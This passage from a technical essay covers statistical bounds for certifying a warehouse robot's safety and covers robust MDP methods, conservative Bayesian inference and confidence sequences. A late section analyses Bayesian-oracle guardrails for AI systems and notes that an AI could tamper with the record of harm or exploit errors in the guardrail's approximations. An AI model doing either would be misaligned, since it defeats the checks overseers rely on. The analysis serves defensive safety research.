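| Confidence limits for q and r, error 2.5% each | 5.2% |
| Posterior limits for q and r, uniform priors, error 2.5% each | 5.2% |
| Posterior of f(θ) itself, uniform priors | just over 4% |
| Posterior of f(θ) itself, with last year's robot in the prior | 3.3% |

The drop from 5.2% to 4% comes from abandoning the union bound. A frequentist can get nearly the same reduction by applying the exact rule directly to the 410 outcomes, which gives 4.1%. Only the further drop to 3.3% comes from prior information. Without the union bound, however, the 4% covers only one policy and one requirement.

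Published experiments usually mix these effects. They often add another, because the frequentist competitor relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose to begin with.

### A set that need not contain the true model

Petrik and Russell compare three ways of building a set for each row of the transition table. Their lower bounds on reward correspond to upper bounds on failure.

The Hoeffding set is an L1 ball around the observed transition frequencies. Its squared radius grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. If the number of states doubles, each row therefore needs about twice as many visits to keep the same radius, and there are twice as many rows, so the total data needed roughly quadruples.

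The credible set is also an L1 ball, but its centre is the posterior mean. To set the radius, an analyst draws many possible rows from the posterior and picks the smallest radius that contains the required share of them.

Their own method, RSVF ("robustification with sensible value functions"), does not require its set to contain the true row. A value function lists the expected future reward from each state, and value iteration uses a row only to compute the average value of the next state. So the bound on reward is valid if the worst average over the set is no higher than the true average.

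This shortcut depends on conditioning on the data. In a frequentist analysis, the value function varies with the data, and a bound that holds for any value function chosen beforehand may fail for one chosen using the data. A confidence set that contains the true row avoids this problem because the resulting bound holds for every value function at once. In a Bayesian analysis, conditioning on the data fixes the value function, so the analyst can read the bound on the row's average value directly from the posterior.

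RSVF cannot know the final value function before it has built the sets, so it alternates between the two:

1. Start with a guess at the value function.
2. For each row, find a level that the average next value exceeds with posterior probability 1 − δ/(number of rows).
3. Build the smallest L1 ball that contains, for every value function on the list so far, at least one distribution whose average is no higher than that level.
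4. Compute the best policy against the worst case over these balls, which gives a new value function.
5. If the balls are also safe for the new value function, stop. Otherwise add it to the list and return to step 2.

When the list contains only one value function, the ball shrinks to a single distribution. This distribution is almost certainly not the true one, but the bound still holds with the stated posterior probability. The loop may never stop by itself, and if it doesn't, Petrik and Russell use credible sets for the rows that still fail.

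A small calculation shows how much each ingredient contributes. Suppose a state has five successors with values 1 to 5, and each appeared 20 times in 100 visits. The estimated average is 3, and the methods give these 95% lower bounds:

| Method | Lower bound on the average |
|---|---|
| L1 ball from Hoeffding's inequality | 2.28 |
| L1 ball from the posterior, uniform prior | about 2.5 |
| Hoeffding's inequality applied to this one average | 2.51 |
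| Bell-curve approximation for this one average | 2.77 |
| 5% point of the posterior for this average, as in RSVF | 2.77 |

Bounding a single average gives both frequentists and Bayesians tighter bounds, and the uniform prior adds almost nothing once there are 100 visits. The bound from the normal approximation has only approximate coverage, and a frequentist can use it only if the five values were fixed before the test. With fixed values, though, most of RSVF's advantage is available without a prior.

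A middle course is to require a valid bound for each value function separately rather than for all of them at once. In large samples the posterior for a row is roughly normal. With five successors, an ellipsoid that reaches 1.645 standard deviations in every direction gives each value function a 95% bound, but it contains the true row with a posterior probability of only about 39%. A 95% credible ellipsoid has to reach 3.08 standard deviations with five successors and 11.1 with 100, which is nearly seven times the 1.645 needed for a single value function.

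Vishal Gupta had already built sets that are not confidence regions in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2015). Petrik and Russell cite his paper when they say that sets that need not be confidence regions are smaller but may be harder to construct. They add that his setting differs too much from theirs for his sets to apply directly to MDPs.

### What the tests of RSVF measured

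In the single-state simulation described earlier, RSVF gave tighter bounds than the credible sets, which gave tighter bounds than Hoeffding's. RSVF's bounds were false about 5% of the time, as allowed, and the other two methods produced no false bounds.

Petrik and Russell drew the true rows from the prior that the methods used, so this test can't show what happens when the prior is wrong.

They also made the Hoeffding sets smaller than the theory permits by treating every transition missing from the log as impossible. This narrows the gap with the Bayesian methods, but it is the same mistake as deleting the transition to the stairwell.

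Another single-state test used real prior information. The successors were stock levels in a shop, and demand followed a normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown mean. This time the credible sets were much tighter than Hoeffding's. Much of that gain probably comes from the formula for demand, which reduces a row of five probabilities to one unknown number. A frequentist who trusted the formula could use it too, as Schnitzer and colleagues did with the rover's satellite channels.

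Results on the full MDPs were more mixed. On RiverSwim, a small standard benchmark, credible sets with an uninformative prior gave only slightly tighter bounds than Hoeffding sets, while RSVF's bounds were clearly tighter than both. RiverSwim has one fixed transition model, so the true model was not drawn from the prior. Even so, none of the robust methods produced a false bound in 100 repetitions.

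The other full MDP concerned an invasive species, where a manager decides at each step whether to apply a treatment. Here the prior came from a model of population growth, which helped the credible sets, but RSVF did better still, again without a false bound. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018) reported an earlier version of this test, in which RSVF's bounds were tighter than the credible sets' by almost a factor of 2.

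An error rate of zero where 5% or 10% is allowed means that even RSVF is too cautious. Russel and Petrik blame the union bound over states, the approximate construction of the sets, and the assumption that each row can take its worst case independently of the others. In the warehouse robot example, two unknowns are enough to create slack. The posterior probability that f(θ) is below 5% is about 99%, so the "95%" bound of 5.2% from separate limits is in fact a bound at about 99%. With this much slack, a moderately wrong prior could weaken the guarantee somewhat before a test of this kind revealed it.

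The number of posterior draws raises a smaller doubt. The population model has 20 population levels and two actions, hence 40 rows. The test allowed a total error of 10%, so the set for each row may miss the true transition probabilities with probability 0.25%. Petrik and Russell used 1,000 posterior draws per row, so the size of each set depends on the two or three most extreme draws.

They also note that the choice of prior can make RSVF's advantage arbitrarily large or small, so the factor of 2 is specific to that model.

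### The shape of the set

Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, varied the shape of the set separately from the statistical school, which helps to show where these gains come from. They compared L1 balls with L∞ balls, which limit the largest change to any single probability. They also gave each successor a weight, so that changes to some probabilities count more toward the set's size limit than changes to others. A successor gets a heavy weight if its value is far from the middle of the range, as the stairwell's would be. The experiment used 100 samples for each state and action, and the table shows the guaranteed return at 95% confidence (higher is better).

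| Benchmark | Hoeffding, L1, no weights | Hoeffding, L∞, weights | Credible, L1, no weights | Credible, L1, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 490 | 7,156 | 2,278 | 21,591 |
| Invasive species | −110,656 | −42,236 | −107,348 | −7,552 |
| Shop inventory | 184 | 242 | 295 | 419 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3.5 | 26.0 | 23.9 | 26.4 |

On three of the four benchmarks, a Hoeffding set with a well-chosen shape gave a tighter bound than a credible set with a poorly chosen shape. In RiverSwim, all three unweighted frequentist sets gave a value of exactly 490, which suggests that they were wide enough to allow the worst possible return.

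When both methods use weights, the credible sets still give tighter bounds in every experiment, by a factor of three on RiverSwim and by very little on the pole. But their prior was uniform only over the successors that appeared in the data. Russel and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the prior somewhat informative. This is a serious weakness for a safety claim, because the prior again rules out every transition missing from the log. They report guaranteed returns but no error rates, so a reader can't check whether any of the guarantees were false.

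The weights also affect coverage. The frequentist theorems assume the weights are fixed, and Russel and colleagues assume that a rough estimate of the value function is available for computing them. If an engineer computes that estimate from the same log, the theorems no longer apply as stated. The posterior probability of a credible set is unaffected, for the same reason that RSVF may use a value function computed from the data.

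### Linearly updating intervals

Suilen and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, keep an interval for every transition and revise it as data arrive. Each interval from l to u comes with a minimum and a maximum strength, which express how many earlier observations it is worth. After k occurrences in N visits, the new limits are

(s · l + k)/(s + N) and (s · u + k)/(s + N),

where s is normally the maximum strength. If some successor's observed share lies outside its interval, the data conflict with the prior, and the method switches to the minimum strength for the limits concerned. It then adds N to both strengths.

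Suppose the interval for the chance of tipping over is 5% to 15%, with a minimum strength of 50 and a maximum of 100, and the robot then tips over in 30 of 100 reversals. The observed 30% conflicts with the interval, so the update uses the minimum strength, and the new interval is between 21.7% and 25%. With the maximum strength, it would have moved only to between 17.5% and 22.5%. In a row with three or more successors, a conflict can widen an interval.

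By default, Suilen and colleagues start from an interval of 0.0001 to 0.9999 with strengths 5 and 10. For the warehouse log, these settings give a worst-case bound of 4.8%, lower than the confidence set's 5.2%, but the intervals carry no coverage guarantee. Their width shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the error in an observed share shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. For a transition with a true probability of 0.2, an interval updated once with all the visits contains 0.2 in about 63% of logs with 100 visits and about 9% of logs with 10,000. In 43% of the longer logs, its upper limit is below the true probability.

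The intervals converge to the true probabilities as data accumulate, and Suilen and colleagues say that a wrong interval will be corrected later. This is useful for learning a good policy, but for someone who has to certify safety today, it is a much weaker guarantee than 95% coverage.

### The PAC intervals in the same paper

As an alternative, the paper offers PAC intervals from Hoeffding's inequality and claims that all of them are correct together with probability at least 1 − γ. The formula in the published version does not give this guarantee, because it divides the half-width of a single interval by the number of transitions, while the union bound requires dividing the error rate γ. With 1,450 transitions, 1,000 visits and γ = 0.01, the printed formula gives a half-width of 0.000035. The correct formula gives 0.079, which is more than 2,000 times as wide. A later version of the paper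 fixes the formula and acknowledges the error in a footnote. The error was probably only in the text, because intervals that narrow would have behaved almost like point estimates in the experiments, whereas the PAC bounds reported there were mostly conservative.

A second problem remains in the corrected version. Hoeffding's inequality is about the observed share k/N, but Suilen and colleagues centre their intervals on the most probable value under a Dirichlet posterior whose prior parameters all equal 10. That amounts to adding nine imaginary observations of every successor. For a row with b successors, the centre is

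(k + 9)/(N + 9b).

The robot's 10 falls in 100 reversals then count as 16.1% instead of 10%. With two successors and the error share above, the shift always stays below half of the interval's half-width, so the practical harm is limited. In a row with ten successors, the shift can make the interval invalid. If one successor has a probability of 0.99, it will occur about 89 times in 90 visits, but the interval will be centred at 54% and reach only up to 81%, so it misses the true value in every such log. The effect of the imaginary observations becomes negligible with enough visits.

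The method reuses the full error rate after every update, a further gap that Kueffner and colleagues identified. To get the guarantee, an engineer should centre the intervals on the raw shares and divide the error rate across both transitions and updates.

### Six environments and a change of rules

Suilen and colleagues tested four methods: linearly updating intervals, PAC intervals, UCRL2 and plain point estimates. They used six environments, with 100 repetitions each. UCRL2 is a reinforcement learning algorithm that builds confidence sets and normally acts as if the most favourable model in them were true. They kept this optimistic assumption for exploration but used the worst case to compute the final policy.

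The linearly updating intervals led to an optimal policy first in every environment, although PAC intervals did about as well on two of them. UCRL2 was the slowest. On a chain of 30 states, where an unlucky step sends the agent back to the start, the two interval methods chose wrong actions after about five runs and needed about 100 runs to recover. UCRL2 did the same after about 1,000 runs and recovered only after 100,000.

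The point estimates did worst in a betting game where each bet has a 20% chance of winning. The player starts with 10 coins and should keep them. A policy that prepares for the worst case keeps them from the start, but the point estimates took almost 10,000 runs to settle on the best policy.

To judge the bounds, Suilen and colleagues subtracted each policy's real reward from the reward guaranteed in the learned model. A difference above zero means the guarantee was false. The difference was often above zero for point estimates. It was generally but not always below zero for the three set-based methods, of which the linearly updating intervals came closest to the real reward.

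This is weaker evidence for tighter bounds than it appears, because each method collected its own data by exploring with its own model. A tight bound may reflect more visits to the states that matter. The plots also show averages over the repetitions, and the average can be below zero even when many individual runs are above it. Because so little is known about coverage, one can conclude at most that an agent using linearly updating intervals learns good policies quickly and that its predictions are usually cautious.

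Suilen and colleagues also tested the methods on transition probabilities that change. They swapped the probabilities after between 100 and 100,000 runs, which on the chain made the opposite action best. They capped the strengths of the linearly updating intervals, for example at 20 and 30, so that all past data counted for at most 30 observations. Only these intervals found the best policy both before and after the swap. A lower cap made them adapt faster, but it slows convergence while the probabilities stay the same.

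This test excluded PAC intervals because a guarantee computed for one set of transition probabilities no longer applies once those probabilities change. The agent also had to take some random actions, especially on the chain. A robot that always follows the route it currently rates best would collect no evidence that another route had become safer.

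## Combining the two into one safety claim

Engineers who calculate the risk of a nuclear plant need one failure probability for each safety system. The reports they receive usually give a bound and a confidence level instead, such as "at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands, with 99% confidence". When Britain licensed the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the evidence supported 1 in 10,000 for its software-based protection system. A review then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that some people seem to have argued that anyone reasonably confident in 1 in 10,000 could claim 1 in 1,000 and treat it as the true value. Bishop and colleagues worked out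 when that argument holds.

### One number for the next run

Suppose an engineer's posterior gives probability 1 − δ to f(θ) ≤ ε, and she knows nothing else about its shape. In the worst case, the share 1 − δ sits exactly at ε and the remaining share δ belongs to systems that always fail. The chance that the next run fails is the posterior average, so

P( next run fails | D ) ≤ (1 − δ) · ε + δ · 1 = ε + δ − εδ.

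The doubt δ counts just as much as the failure probability ε. If the engineer believes the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, she must be 99.91% sure of that to justify treating it as 1 in 1,000.

In the running example with a uniform prior, the 95% credible bound gives a limit of 5.3% per run. She can lower it by choosing another δ:

| δ | Credible bound ε | Limit on the chance that the next run fails |
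|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.299% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 0.46% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.69% | 0.79% |
| 0.01% | 0.92% | 0.93% |

All these limits describe the same posterior, so the engineer may pick the smallest after seeing the log. Since ε is about ln(1/δ)/1001, the sum ε + δ is smallest when δ is close to 1/1001. Even then, the limit is about eight times the posterior average of 0.1%, because the rule allows for systems that always fail, which a thousand clean runs have ruled out. An engineer who has the whole posterior should therefore report its average. The rule is for someone who has only ε and δ, for instance from an expert who can't give more detail.

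If new runs without a failure follow the expert's statement, the limit drops quickly. A system that always fails can't complete even one clean run, so the worst prior has to move its doubtful share to a lower failure probability. For an expert who claims a failure probability of at most 0.05%, Bishop and colleagues obtained these limits:

| Clean runs after the claim | Expert 95% sure | Expert 99% sure |
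|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.05% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.23% | 0.085% |
| 100 | 0.069% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 0.052% | 0.050% |

The runs must be new. If the expert's confidence already rests on a thousand clean runs, using them again would count the same evidence twice. The limit also never falls below the 0.05% that the expert claimed, however long the record, unless she adds a further belief. If she is 90% sure that the software contains no faults at all, and 99% sure that its failure probability is at most 0.05%, a thousand clean runs bring the limit down to 0.0032%. (Conservative Bayesian inference applies the same worst-prior reasoning to other claims.)

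Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, replace the assumption that a system always fails if the claim about it is wrong with a cap ε_max on its failure probability, which gives a limit of (1 − δ) · ε + δ · ε_max. For an aircraft type with a claimed failure probability of one in a billion per flight, 99% confidence in that claim, and a cap of 1 in 1,000, the limit is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claim. Proving a still lower ε would hardly change this limit, and only less doubt, a lower cap or accident-free operation would reduce it much. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where a careful assessment turned out badly wrong, and recommend that regulators study how often safety claims have been wrong and by how much. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, returned to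 the problem that such expensive analyses are so often wrong.

The single number is safe to use in a calculation that adds risks, but not in every calculation. Suppose the two identical brakes share an unknown failure probability that is at most 0.299%, with 95% posterior probability. The limit for one brake is then 5.3%, and squaring it gives 0.28% for both failing together. The correct limit is 5.0%, because in the doubtful 5% of cases both brakes may always fail. Bishop and colleagues also warn against using powers of the number to predict a long series of runs. As with the posterior average earlier, the result is too pessimistic. It gives practically no chance of another thousand clean runs, although the 0.299% limit and its 95% probability imply a chance of at least 0.95 × 0.99701^1000, or about 4.8%.

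### The same sum for a confidence bound

With a confidence bound, δ is a share of repeated data sets, so the derivation above doesn't apply. A similar limit holds if the engineer fixes ε before the test and deploys the robot only if the computed bound U(D) is at most ε. For any θ, a deployed robot's first run can fail in two ways:

- The bound was false, so U(D) < f(θ). This happens in at most a share δ of tests.
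- The bound was true, so f(θ) ≤ U(D) ≤ ε. The run then fails with probability at most ε.

Hence, for every θ,

P( robot passes the test and its first run fails | θ ) ≤ ε + δ.

This probability covers the test and the deployment together, including cases where the robot fails the test and nobody deploys it. In the running example the limit is 5.3%, but the exact probability of a clean log followed by a failure is p(1 − p)^1000, which is at most 0.037% for any p.

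Neither figure is the probability that the next run fails, given the clean log. If the robot's true p were 10%, a thousand clean runs would be extremely unlikely, so the joint probability would be practically zero. But if those clean runs had happened anyway, the next run would still fail with probability 10%. Calculating the probability of failure given this log requires a prior.

### A prior for tightness and coverage for validity

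An engineer can also use her prior to shape a confidence set without making the set's validity depend on it. She keeps every θ whose posterior density is more than δ times its prior density. With δ = 5%, she discards a model only if the data have made it at least 20 times less plausible than it was under the prior.

The proof extends the gambler's argument from the section on early stopping to any model. When she bets against the true θ, her capital is R(θ), the prior density at θ divided by the posterior density at θ, and it starts at 1.

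1. Let m(x) be the probability that the current posterior gives to the next observation x. By Bayes' rule, observing x multiplies R by m(x)/P(x | θ).
2. The data come from the true θ, so the average multiplier is Σ P(x | θ) · m(x)/P(x | θ) = Σ m(x), which is at most 1. On average, R therefore never grows.
3. Imagine stopping as soon as R reaches 1/δ. The average of R at that moment is still at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ, as Ville's inequality states.
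4. The rule discards the true θ only if R reaches 1/δ, so the set contains the true θ at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof requires that the prior be positive at the true θ, since otherwise the ratio is undefined, and that the engineer choose the prior before seeing the data. It does not require that θ was drawn from the prior. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, prove the result for any model with a computable posterior, even one whose posterior must be approximated by simulation. They call the prior a "working" prior to stress that it is only a tool.

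For the thousand clean runs and δ = 5%, a uniform prior gives the 0.99% bound calculated earlier, and the Beta(1, 9999) prior gives 0.31%. The credible bound with the second prior was 0.027%, but no rule with 95% coverage can report less than 0.299% after a thousand clean runs. If it did, a robot with a failure rate just above the reported value would produce a clean log, and so a false bound, more than 5% of the time. An optimistic prior can therefore remove most of the increase in the bound that comes from being allowed to stop at any time, but it can't bring the bound below 0.299%.

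If the optimistic prior is wrong and three of the thousand runs fail, the credible bound is 0.07% and the ratio set extends to 1.69%. The set would extend to 1.64% under a uniform prior, so even this badly wrong prior barely widens it. A true failure rate of 0.3% is above the credible bound but well inside the ratio set. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas report the same pattern in experiments with draws from a finite population. An accurate prior gave the narrowest sets, and a very inaccurate one gave wider sets that were still valid. They describe the loss from a risky prior as "a relatively low statistical price" and suggest a uniform prior for people with no idea of the truth.

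The rule also works for a whole transition model. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) covers data with several categories, using Dirichlet-type priors. For the slow-driving warehouse robot, the engineer can keep every pair (q, r) whose joint posterior density exceeds 5% of its prior density, then find the largest failure probability among those pairs.

| Method for 500 departures and 100 reversals | Uniform priors | With last year's robot in the prior |
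|---|---|---|
| Credible bound | just over 4% | 3.3% |
| Ratio set for the pair (q, r), valid at any stopping time | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| Separate ratio sets for q and r, error 2.5% each | 8.1% | not computed |

Using last year's log tightens the ratio bound from 7.0% to 6.2%. If last year's robot had different wheels, the credible bound of 3.3% may be wrong, but the 6.2% bound still comes from a rule that is wrong in at most 5% of tests.

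### Bayes-assisted intervals and PAC-Bayes bounds

If the number of runs is fixed in advance, an engineer can choose how to divide the permitted error between the two ends of an interval. A two-sided 95% interval usually allows 2.5% at each end, which gives an upper limit of 0.37% after a thousand runs without a failure. An engineer who expects few failures can put the whole 5% on the upper end and get 0.299%, but the lower limit is then weaker when the log contains many failures. Statisticians call an interval Bayes-assisted when its procedure is chosen, from all those with the required coverage, to give small sets on average under the prior.

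Survey statisticians with only a few respondents in each district have the same problem as an engineer with rarely visited states, so they borrow information from other districts. *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas* (2018) explains that the resulting credible intervals have 95% coverage on average over all districts, but not for each one. Bayes-assisted intervals have 95% coverage for each district.

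Hoff (2021), in *Bayes-optimal prediction with frequentist coverage control*, shows how to combine prior information with a coverage guarantee optimally when predicting a new observation. If the prior information is accurate, the prediction region is smaller on average than other regions with the same coverage. If it is inaccurate, the coverage still holds, but the region can become much wider. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that this defeats the purpose of using a prior. For a safety claim, a wide region is still better than a false credible bound, because the deployer can see that the region is wide but can't see that the bound is false.

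PAC-Bayes bounds use a prior in a similar way, but usually over policies or predictors instead of transition models. Suppose the engineer fixes a prior π over policies before the test and picks a distribution ρ over policies afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ over n test cases, the gap between the observed and true failure rates under ρ, measured on a logarithmic scale, is at most about (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/n, where KL(ρ‖π) measures how far ρ is from π. The prior need not be true because the proof uses it only as a set of weights. For each single policy, the observed failure rate is unlikely to be far from the true one, and this still holds for an average over policies with any weights fixed before the test. The KL term accounts for changing the weights after seeing the data. If the prior spreads its weight evenly over 50 policies and the engineer picks one with no failures in 1,000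 test cases, the 95% bound on its failure rate is 1.1%. If she had given that policy a prior weight of one in a million, the bound would be 2.1%.

### Bounding an AI system's probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the posterior-to-prior argument to a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks those too likely to cause harm. The paper calls a candidate model of the world a theory. In an MDP, a theory contains the transition probabilities, and the probability of harm is the chance that the action leads to a harmful state.

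They illustrate the problem with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its predictions, the majority can outweigh the member who correctly foresees harm. If it always follows the most pessimistic member, its estimate of the harm is never too low, but a single crank can block every action. Their solution is to keep only the members whose theories are still plausible given the data and follow the most pessimistic of those.

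They first prove, by the argument given above for R(θ), that with probability at least 1 − δ the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability. They then rank the theories by posterior probability and call a theory "plausible" if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set of plausible theories contains the true theory at all times. In that case, the highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true one, for every action and at every moment.

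Suppose 99% of the posterior is on theories in which an untried ramp is safe and 1% is on a theory in which half of all robots fall off it. The posterior average chance of harm is 0.5%, so a guardrail that blocks actions whose average exceeds 1% would allow the ramp. If the guardrail uses the set instead, it blocks the ramp when α = 0.5%, because the pessimistic theory stays in the set, and allows it when α = 2%, because that theory drops out.

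To set α correctly, the engineer must know at least a lower bound on the prior probability of the true theory. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α has to be below 0.005%. The ratio rule doesn't need this bound because it compares each theory's posterior with its own prior, but it may keep any number of improbable, pessimistic theories that the data can't refute. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues' set is always finite when α is positive.

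The guarantee requires a countable list of theories that includes the exact truth and gives it positive prior probability. A uniform density over p gives each value probability zero, so it does not qualify without a grid or an argument about densities like the one above. It is also hard to imagine a list that includes a complete and correct theory of the robot's surroundings if the robot works outside a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues suggest that bounds based on partial explanations might avoid the need for a complete theory.

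They also prove a result for independent observations that doesn't require α. After enough data, the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability assigns a harm probability at least as high as the true one. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, so an engineer can't tell whether the guarantee already applies.

#### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues ran their test on a game with ten possible actions. Each action has ten binary features, and a hidden list of ten binary weights determines its average reward, so there are 1,024 possible lists. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the actions with the highest average reward are also the most likely to cause an explosion. A game lasts at most 25 moves, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

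With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that uses the posterior-average probability of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse. When α was large, it usually underestimated the harm of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

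These results make a fairly weak practical case for the method. The guarantee held only at a setting that was too cautious to be of much use. The game also drew the hidden weights from the same uniform distribution used as the prior, so it could not show the method's main advantage over the posterior average, protection against a poor prior.

Any guardrail that judges actions one at a time can allow a high total risk. Even when the guardrail used the true theory, the agent often died if actions with up to a 10% chance of harm were permitted. At 10% each, 25 actions in a row cause an explosion with probability 93%. A deployer needs a limit for the whole series of actions, and the threshold for each action must be much lower.

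Bengio and colleagues discuss an AI system that tampers with the record of harm. As long as the record is accurate, no data can distinguish the theory "harm occurred" from the theory "harm was recorded". A small enough α keeps both in the set, so the guardrail can treat the first act of tampering as harmful. They also list open problems, including how to compute the posterior, how to find the pessimistic theory quickly, and how to allow for errors in a neural network that approximates either the posterior or that theory. An agent might learn to exploit those errors.

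Later proposals build on the Bayesian predictor as a guardrail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability that another AI's action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. Its estimates become undefined for scenarios with a probability of practically zero, so the guardrail may also refuse questions with very improbable premises. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the guardrail withholds a prediction if making it would raise the log odds of harm by a set amount or more compared with staying silent. The paper defines the remaining risk over the whole deployment, which addresses the problem of 25 actions in a row. The threshold includes a margin for estimation error, and somebody has to choose its size.

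### A claim with separate lines

An engineer can also leave the numbers uncombined and give each its own line. Suppose the warehouse robot completes 1,000 clean runs at the site where it will work. Before that, its maker tested it at 100 other warehouses, chosen at random from those of its customers, with 3,066 clean runs at each. The claim might read:

| Line | Statement |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The robot completes a run without entering the stairwell. Policy and software fixed before the test. |
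| Evidence | 1,000 runs at this site, none of which failed. Number of runs fixed in advance. No other test series at this site. |
| Confidence bound | The failure probability is at most 0.299%, by a rule that errs in at most 5% of repeated tests, whatever the robot. |
| Credible bound | Given this log and a uniform prior, the failure probability is at most 0.299% with probability 95%. |
| Prior | Uniform between 0 and 1. It ignores the other 100 sites. Jeffreys' prior would give a credible bound of 0.19%. |
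| Next run | Posterior-average failure probability 0.1% (0.05% with Jeffreys' prior). |
| Next 1,000 runs | 50% chance of no failure (71% with Jeffreys' prior). |
| Untested sites | The violation risk for a bound of 0.3% is at most 3%, with 95% confidence over the choice of the 100 sites and the runs there. |
| Assumptions | Runs are independent, with the same failure probability in the test and in service. The log records every failure. New sites come from the same population as the 100. |

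If the engineer had calculated the bounds from a transition model, she would also have to list the assumptions that the states satisfy the Markov property and that the graph contains every possible transition. If she had kept the option of stopping early or testing longer, she would need to state a confidence bound that allows for this, such as the 0.99% from the ratio rule, but the credible bound would stay the same.

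The two bounds agree to three decimal places, but both are computed from the same thousand runs, so they are not independent confirmations. If those runs were unrepresentative, both bounds would be misleading. A manufacturer would therefore be wrong to multiply the two 5% errors and claim 99.75% confidence.

A deployer may add the following:

- **Failure probabilities for different hazards.** If the robot can also hit a worker, its total failure probability is at most the sum of the two bounds. The errors add too, so two 95% bounds give a 90% bound on the total. Posterior averages can be added without any such loss.
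- **A credible bound and its δ**, by the formula ε + δ − εδ, if she has no posterior average.
- **Doubt about the assumptions and the δ of a credible bound.** Both are probabilities given what she knows. Bishop and colleagues give the example of 4,602 clean demands, which support a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 with 99% probability if the tests are representative and every failure shows up. An assessor who gives a 2% probability to one of these conditions being false can claim only about 97%.
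- **The violation risk and its ε**, for the first run at a randomly chosen new site. This gives the 3.3% calculated earlier, provided that the population bound is true.

The 5% for the confidence bound should not be added to the 5% for the credible bound. Both describe errors about the same robot, but the first is the share of repeated tests in which the confidence bound fails, and the second is the probability that the credible bound is wrong given this log. The sum would be meaningful only if robots really came from the prior, and even then it would describe an average over all logs.

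She also should not add the 3% violation risk to the bound for her own site, because that figure is for an untested site and she has a thousand runs from hers. She could use the results from the other 100 sites to build a better prior for her site, which would probably lower the credible bound substantially. The "prior" line would then have to mention those results, so that nobody counts them again as separate evidence for the same site.
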